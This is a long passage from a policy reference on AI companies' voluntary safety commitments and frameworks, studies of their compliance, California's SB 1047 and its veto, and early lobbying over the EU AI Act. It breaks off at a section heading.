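Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), signers agreed to test major new models by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Testers, including outside experts, would look for biological and cyber risks and check whether a model could copy itself. Signers also agreed to share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect unreleased weights from thieves and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would mark AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on each significant release, study harms such as discrimination, and build systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

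None of the eight points required a company to hold back a model that did badly in testing. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, so on a literal reading they did not apply to a model that only equalled the best. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues took effect.

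Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. The original version graded models from low to critical risk in four areas, and OpenAI would release only those that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. According to The Decoder, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development.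 An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, and commits the company to tests that should give warning before a model reaches one. Later versions added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and risks from models used only inside the company.

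Governments then asked a wider group of companies for the same kind of document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the text archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signers included Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai of China, as well as the leading American developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later. Each signer promised to do the following:

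- Publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them.
- Check how close its models came to those thresholds, before deployment and, where appropriate, during training.
- Refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

The last of these was the closest the industry came to a common promise to stop. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, singled it out for praise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But each company would still choose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and could change its approach as the science developed if it explained the change publicly.

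### How a test result leads to a safeguard

Safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments. A company cannot know in advance which dangerous skills its future models will have, so it promises that if a model shows a certain skill, then certain protections will follow. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is the best example, because Anthropic has acted on it. Under the versions of its policy in force from October 2024 until February 2026, the process ran roughly as follows:

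1. Anthropic fixed the threshold. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with a serious chance of catastrophic damage.
2. Staff made a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. They had to make a positive case that the model was still far enough from the threshold.
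3. If they could not make that case, the model needed a set of protections called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger security against theft of the weights.
4. If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would not train or deploy the model.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, without knowing whether the model had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies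 finish.

The mechanism therefore worked in one respect, because Anthropic added real protections when it could not rule out danger. It is still unclear what the company would do at the fourth step. It described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable and had the safeguards ready at launch, so it never had to withhold a release to keep its promise to stop.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can adopt voluntary commitments faster than legislatures can pass laws. The first seven companies signed about two months after Altman's Senate testimony, while California did not pass SB 53 until September 2025. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, argued that binding rules would take time to get through the legislative process, and that the commitments offered some accountability and a possible framework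 for government action in the meantime. Voluntary schemes also let companies try different methods and follow the same commitments in countries with different legal systems.

Supporters also see the commitments as preparation for later law, and good evidence supports this view. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all require developers to write a framework for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's claim to some credit for this is self-interested, but GovAI also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Legislatures that wanted such a document in 2025 could look at several existing ones and ask for something companies had already shown they could produce.

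Companies can also compete on safety, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". If one company publishes a serious policy, customers, employees and journalists may ask its rivals why they have none. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and some companies later built classifiers against biological weapons. It is hard to say how much of this they would have done anyway, because the Seoul commitments and the prospect of regulation also encouraged these steps.

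Voluntary commitments can also change how a company works internally. Anthropic hoped that its policy would make staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it credits the ASL-3 requirement with pushing it to develop more accurate classifiers. Outsiders cannot fully check that account, but it is plausible, because a safety team can make a stronger case for engineers and time when it can point to a published rule.

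### The case against them

No official can fine a company for breaking a voluntary commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list what a company can do instead of complying fully: decline to take part, claim to take part while changing nothing, keep only some of its promises, or keep them in ways nobody can verify. The public may meanwhile believe that somebody has dealt with the problem. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, but a company that openly amends its promise before acting has not obviously deceived anyone. The White House accord of September 2026 and the pledges that month to let outside evaluators into the laboratories have the same weakness.

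Companies also set their own thresholds and can move them. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains several examples:

- In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had left teams less time to improve their tests.
- In the same revision it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help would lead to more testing, where it had previously triggered stricter safeguards automatically.
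- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people against whom ASL-3 security had to protect.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 eight days after that last change. The company justified the change by saying that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that such people were more likely to get around the safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. That reasoning may well be sound, but Anthropic had made a standard easier to meet just before facing it, and nobody outside the company had to agree. The log also contains additions, such as a new threshold for models that speed up AI research, so not every revision loosened the policy.

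The deeper difficulty is competitive pressure. A company that delays a model for safety bears the whole cost in lost sales, while everyone benefits, including rivals that did not delay. If a rival releases a similar model anyway, the delay may bring little benefit. Pressure can also weaken a commitment without changing its text. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 revision came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A company can do this without breaking a framework that commits it to testing but sets no minimum time for the tests.

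### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each scored 0 or 1. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. They searched the public documents of all 16 signers, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each indicator, and did not count leaks or press reports.

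The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero in that category, so the other five averaged a little over 50%.

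These figures measure public evidence of compliance and may understate compliance itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the promise of public reporting, companies never agreed to disclose how they met their commitments, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some promises also suited some signers poorly, since a firm that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights of its own to protect. The study's criticism that the White House created no way to monitor the promises is more convincing. Two years after the first signatures, outsiders could not tell whether a company that scored zero had an undisclosed programme or none at all.

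Self-reporting has not filled the gap. The G7 set up a scheme in which developers answer a common questionnaire about their practices. Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refer the reader to the company's own website.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent and more varied conduct. For the July edition, the institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

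| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

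The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. They criticised the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, they could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

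The grades are the judgement of a panel that takes extreme risks seriously. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on these risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them leads Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. The index also credits companies for actions none had promised, such as signing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Mistral, which did not answer the survey, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls.

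Mistral's objection does not cover the promise it made by signing the Seoul commitments, which was to produce a safety framework by February 2025. In July 2026, about 17 months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework. It also found that Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, had published none. Whether a company has published a framework depends much less on reviewers' opinions than a grade does, and an open-weight developer can write one as easily as any other developer.

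### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, and outside specialists complained that it contained too little information to judge the model's risks.

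In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments.

Both sides can find support in the texts. In the White House commitments, companies promised a report for "all new significant model public releases", with no exception for experiments, and members of the public were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet neither that promise nor the Seoul pledge to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations sets a deadline. Google's defence looks weak given the purpose of the promise, since a safety report is most useful before people rely on the model, but a breach of the wording is hard to prove. California's legislature removed this ambiguity for the largest developers by requiring publication by launch day.

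### OpenAI's clause on rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for any adjustment. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

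OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts at the frontier. If anyone can use a rival's model to learn how to attack a certain kind of industrial computer, OpenAI's refusal to provide the same information protects few people, because attackers will use the rival's model. The refusal also withholds the information from engineers who defend such computers. A looser rule might then help those engineers and do little extra harm.

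Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers later described the industry's retreat from such commitments as a "moving goalpost". The worry is that each company can apply the same reasoning to the others. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with a similar clause could then compare itself with OpenAI, and each reduction would look small to the company making it.

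OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, and an honest assessor who applied it strictly would probably refuse most adjustments. But OpenAI itself would make the assessment, and its Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, which is why the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove the leadership's power to override that group. The duty to announce an adjustment is the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders can at least contest an adjustment they know about.

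### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Strong proof of safety at the higher levels of danger is now among the industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

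Anthropic will still maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons. It will now also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and goals for its safety work against which it will grade itself. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. A report needs outside review only if it covers "highly capable" models and its public version omits important information. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

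Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern highly capable models:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

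That leaves out the situation in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Judging by the institute's grades, this is the most likely situation. A model that could help experts make a new biological weapon but could not greatly speed up research would not trigger either promise.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone outside the company that a model had reached a threshold. Second, governments had moved slowly, and in the United States the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the safeguards it had envisaged for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security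 agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

These reasons rested on the argument that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, also cited heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation.

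Critics answered that the pledge was supposed to withstand competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every laboratory's safety promises worthless. He also recorded the question of why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The race to the top depends on rivals copying the leader, but rivals can also copy a retreat from safety commitments.

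Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is plausible, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it also had competitors and made the pledge anyway. Anthropic answers that it had expected governments to be coordinating safeguards by the time its models became this dangerous, and they were not. That explains the change, but it also means that the original promise depended on a condition most readers would not have noticed. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went on, had "not yet arisen". Its defenders can therefore say that it warned the public before it had to act on the pledge, which is more honest than breaking it quietly, while its critics can say that it kept the pledge only while doing so was easy.

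Version 3.0 is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul. Companies promised there not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for when competitors are careless. Anthropic could reply that signatories could choose their own thresholds and revise their approach publicly, as it did. OpenAI's clause raises a milder version of the same problem, because it rules out adjustments that meaningfully increase overall risk. If both companies are complying with the Seoul commitments, those commitments constrain them very little.

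Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy, which took effect between 2 April and 26 May 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to the company was still to reverse the retreat on pausing.

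## California's SB 1047 and the split it exposed in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have turned AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. Developers of very large models would have had to write a safety protocol, follow it, and defend it in court if the state thought their precautions inadequate. According to his office, Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments" that the largest AI companies had already made, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic ended up cautiously favourable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

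Under SB 1047, the developer judged whether a model was safe to release, and the attorney general could challenge that judgment in court. The bill did not create a licence, because no official had to approve a model.

### The first and final versions

The first version of SB 1047, archived as the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the finished model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. These capabilities included making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

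A developer could make the determination fairly easily if its new model would score below an already cleared model on every relevant benchmark. A company at the frontier had no such comparison and would have had to rule out abilities in a model that did not yet exist. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) objected to this requirement in March and said the federal government was already dealing with the issue. A developer that failed to make the determination could still go ahead if it protected the weights, built a way to shut the model down, followed official guidance and wrote a detailed testing protocol, provided that no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

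The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped the determination and required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. It still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| | February 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations in training, or similar expected performance; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost, plus some expensively fine-tuned versions |
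| Safety protocol | Filed with a new state office | Published with redactions; attorney general can see the full text |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop all copies in its custody, unless it has ruled out hazardous capabilities | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls |
| Audits | By outsiders "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year from 2026 |
| Whistleblowers | May report violations to the attorney general | May also report dangerous models where nobody has broken a law |
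| Fines | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30%; no harm needed | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%; only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Injunctions and deletion only after harm or an imminent threat; shutdown orders had no such condition | Injunctions available for any violation |

Not all the changes to enforcement favoured the companies. Wiener gave up fines for carelessness that had hurt nobody, but the final text set no explicit conditions for injunctions.

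### Who asked for the August amendments

Most of the August changes match requests from Anthropic. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood and would commit to supporting it only if the legislature made every change on a long list. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state seek large penalties over an inadequate protocol before any accident.

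Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might well require the wrong ones. It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which senior staff, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting. Applying the policy to a first product still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted the law to make companies publish a protocol and be honest about it, but let them decide what it contained. A developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability.

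Wiener amended the bill on 15 August and said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. The main ones were these:

- Fines would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, as Anthropic had asked.
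- The planned Frontier Model Division disappeared, also at Anthropic's request. Its most important tasks, such as writing guidance and rules for auditors, went to an existing state agency overseen by a nine-member board.
- Company officers would no longer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Both Anthropic and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had objected to this.
- Developers and cloud companies would no longer have to publish uniform prices, which start-ups and larger companies had also opposed.
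- Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model would have no duties as a developer. This answered open-source developers as well as Anthropic.

Wiener refused some of Anthropic's other requests. The bill still required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, although Anthropic wanted 15 days, and still required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

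On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between" Anthropic's version and the original. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. The company valued the honesty requirement most, because nothing then stopped a developer from misleading the public about its safety tests. It still worried that auditors would have to judge "reasonable care" and that the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm.

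Anthropic's letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The company had promised support only for a complete set of amendments, so it broke no promise, but Newsom still lacked a full endorsement from a frontier developer.

### The opponents

OpenAI sent Wiener its objections to the bill on the same day, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). It said that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, and that California would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood them. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and that some might leave California. OpenAI suggested that states deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

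Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI's letter objected to state enforcement of the protocols but did not identify any precaution as unreasonable. OpenAI's position was consistent with Altman's Senate testimony in that he had requested a federal agency. But he had also asked for a licence that officials could revoke, which was more than SB 1047 demanded. The three congressional bills that OpenAI endorsed in the letter would have supported the federal AI Safety Institute, research access and education, but none, as the letter describes them, would have imposed a safety duty on the company.

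Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, objected to much more of the bill. On 2 August it replied by letter to Senator Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), in which he accused it and the start-up investor Y Combinator of misleading founders. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would apply to start-ups, expose officers to prosecution for perjury, favour closed models and unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce.

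Some of these complaints were sound. The perjury clause created a criminal risk, though only for wilful falsehood and not for releasing a model that later caused harm, as some critics had claimed. The fine-tuning rule also had no minimum cost at the time, and the August amendments fixed both problems.

The firm's claim about start-ups was weaker. It said many exceeded the $100 million threshold because they had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. It also counted three existing models above 3×10^25 operations, a threshold the bill applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Cheaper chips would not have brought small companies under the main rule either. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen from $100 million to $25 million, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with that much computation.

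Google's letter said the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to the press report *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta told legislators that it would "jeopardize open-source models" and depend on "standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall weights that other people had downloaded. It would still have had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not cause a catastrophe, which is hard to do when any user can try to train the safeguards away. This duty of care was a burden on open models, but it followed from the danger the bill addressed.

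The amendments did not satisfy most opponents. In a letter of 19 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress from California acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". More amendments of the same kind would evidently not have resolved this objection.

### The supporters

The bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode Justice, now called Encode. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, formerly Google Cloud's chief AI scientist, opposed it.

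Elon Musk posted on 26 August that it was a tough call, but that California should "probably pass" the bill. His own company, xAI, trained large models and would probably have had to comply, though he was also a rival and public critic of OpenAI. In September more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, urged Newsom to sign. They were a small share of the workforce, but their support shows that not everyone who knew a company's models agreed with its official letter.

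The legislature was less divided. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Should developers answer before anyone is hurt?

Harrow, the imaginary company from the start of this reference, spends $150 million on computing and $50 million on other non-labour costs to train a model with 2×10^26 operations. In March 2026 it releases the model and lets customers fine-tune it. Its safety protocol contains no test of whether fine-tuning can remove the safeguards, although both versions of SB 1047 would have required the protocol to address that risk. An engineer reports the omission to the attorney general in April. In August criminals remove the safeguards and use the model in attacks on water utilities that cause $600 million in damage.

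Under the bill's February text, the attorney general would have had to sue in April. A court could have fined Harrow up to 10% of its $200 million development cost, or $20 million, even though nobody had been hurt. It could apparently also have ordered a shutdown. After the attacks, it could also have awarded damages and ordered the model deleted.

Under the August text, Harrow could not have been fined in April unless the omission amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could have sought an injunction against further sale, but Calvin points out that California courts grant one only to prevent irreparable injury. After the attacks, Harrow would have faced damages and a fine of up to $15 million, or 10% of its computing cost. The maximum fine equals 2.5% of the losses, so most of the deterrence would have come from the damages.

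Anthropic's July proposal would have given the attorney general fewer grounds to act in April. If Harrow had published its protocol, followed it and described it honestly, the attorney general could have acted only on an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the protocol was poor. Harrow would then have shared liability for the attacks in August. Andreessen Horowitz preferred to punish the criminals under existing laws against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, because it believed the law should penalise bad conduct rather than a technology.

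Holding only users liable for misuse works for most tools. Anthropic agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's maker when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the maker cannot prevent the misuse. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to investigate dangerous uses and take reasonable steps against them. This seems a good answer to the view that only users should be liable. Andreessen Horowitz itself noted that contracts often shield software developers from negligence claims for purely economic losses, which makes it harder to argue that existing law gives developers enough reason to be careful.

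Whether to act before harm or after it is a closer call. Liability after harm lets developers use their own knowledge and change their methods quickly. Anthropic also expected it to appeal to people who doubted the risks, since they could skip precautions "at their own peril". But a sceptical company's mistake could also kill people who had no say in that decision.

Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. A $100 million precaution that removes the risk would therefore be worthwhile for the public but not for the company. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, and Anthropic mentioned the regulation of insurance as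 a possible incentive, but an insurer would need to estimate the probability of the damage.

Enforcement before harm avoids this problem only if a court can recognise inadequate precautions, which was difficult in 2024. Anthropic revised its testing schedule in October, three months after warning against fixed rules. This supports its claim that methods were unsettled, although some of the revisions also made compliance easier. The amended bill partly addressed the difficulty by having courts compare a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A court could then have identified an outlier such as Harrow without first deciding on the ideal test. The comparison would have helped less if the whole industry was careless.

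On balance, the August text handled this better than the February text or Anthropic's proposal. It dropped fines that would have depended on standards nobody could yet state, but kept a court's power to intervene where waiting might cause irreversible harm. It left some uncertainty about how readily the attorney general would ask courts to use that power.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because it selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he warned of a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wrote that any law should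 rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom accepted only part of the opponents' case. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also said a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, which contradicts OpenAI's central argument. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors", and did not say that liability should wait for harm.

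His point about small models had some merit. The bill let officials revise the compute threshold starting in 2027, but they could adjust the $100 million minimum training cost only for inflation. The cheaply trained DeepSeek-V3, released three months after the veto, would have fallen far below that minimum. But this is an argument for a broader law, and the bill's opponents had mostly complained that it covered too much. His point about settings had the same weakness as IBM's 2023 proposal to regulate uses, because catastrophic misuse can happen outside high-risk settings.

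The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Wiener said it left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers (quoted in The Verge, 2024). He was right that the US had no binding safety standards for frontier models, since the White House and Seoul commitments were voluntary.

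### Why disclosure came next

In its August letter, Anthropic had already asked for three things in a future law: transparency about safety practices, incentives to make those practices effective, and as few unrelated burdens as possible. It blamed SB 1047's supporters for neglecting to limit such burdens until very late, which it thought had created avoidable opposition. On 31 October, the company published a call for targeted regulation based on much the same three elements. It urged governments to act within eighteen months and said that SB 1047, though good overall, had failed to win over enough of the people it affected.

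Transparency was the easiest of the three to agree on. The leading developers had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so requiring them to do so would add little. The state would not have to decide which precautions were adequate, which avoided Meta's complaint about missing standards and most of Anthropic's complaint about enforcement before harm. Published test results and incident reports could also supply some of the evidence that Newsom said was lacking. After the veto, he convened academics and industry experts, whose "trust but verify" approach became the basis for SB 53, the disclosure law Wiener carried in 2025.

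Disclosure, however, did not address OpenAI's demand for federal rules. It also left out much of what Anthropic had called essential in August 2024, when the company warned that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That phrase describes the February version of SB 1047 better than the August one. Anthropic had told Newsom that the amended bill let each company decide the details of its own safety protocol.

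## Company positions on Europe's binding rules, 2023 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, about two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Any frontier developer that wanted European customers would have to follow it, so the companies lobbied over which models the strict rules would cover and, later, over how developers could show they had complied.

### What OpenAI asked for

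The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the AI Act in 2021 mainly to regulate uses of AI. A system with a listed high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, would need documentation, risk management and human oversight. General-purpose models fitted this scheme poorly because they have no single purpose, and some lawmakers wanted to class them all as high-risk.

OpenAI objected, according to documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, describes a white paper that the company sent to officials in September 2022. It argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also made these requests:

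- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would class a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.
- Some uses in schools and workplaces should escape the high-risk label, such as drafting exam questions that a person then checks.

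The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. It set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI told TIME it had supported. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's white paper mattered.

In May 2023, the same month he asked senators to require licences for AI developers, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the warning. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told TIME that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation but refused when they proposed to make its own safety practices the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

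The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since Altman wanted the licence only for models far more capable than GPT-3. But a Commission source told TIME that OpenAI's staff, when they visited in June 2022, "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

### The proposal to rely on codes of conduct

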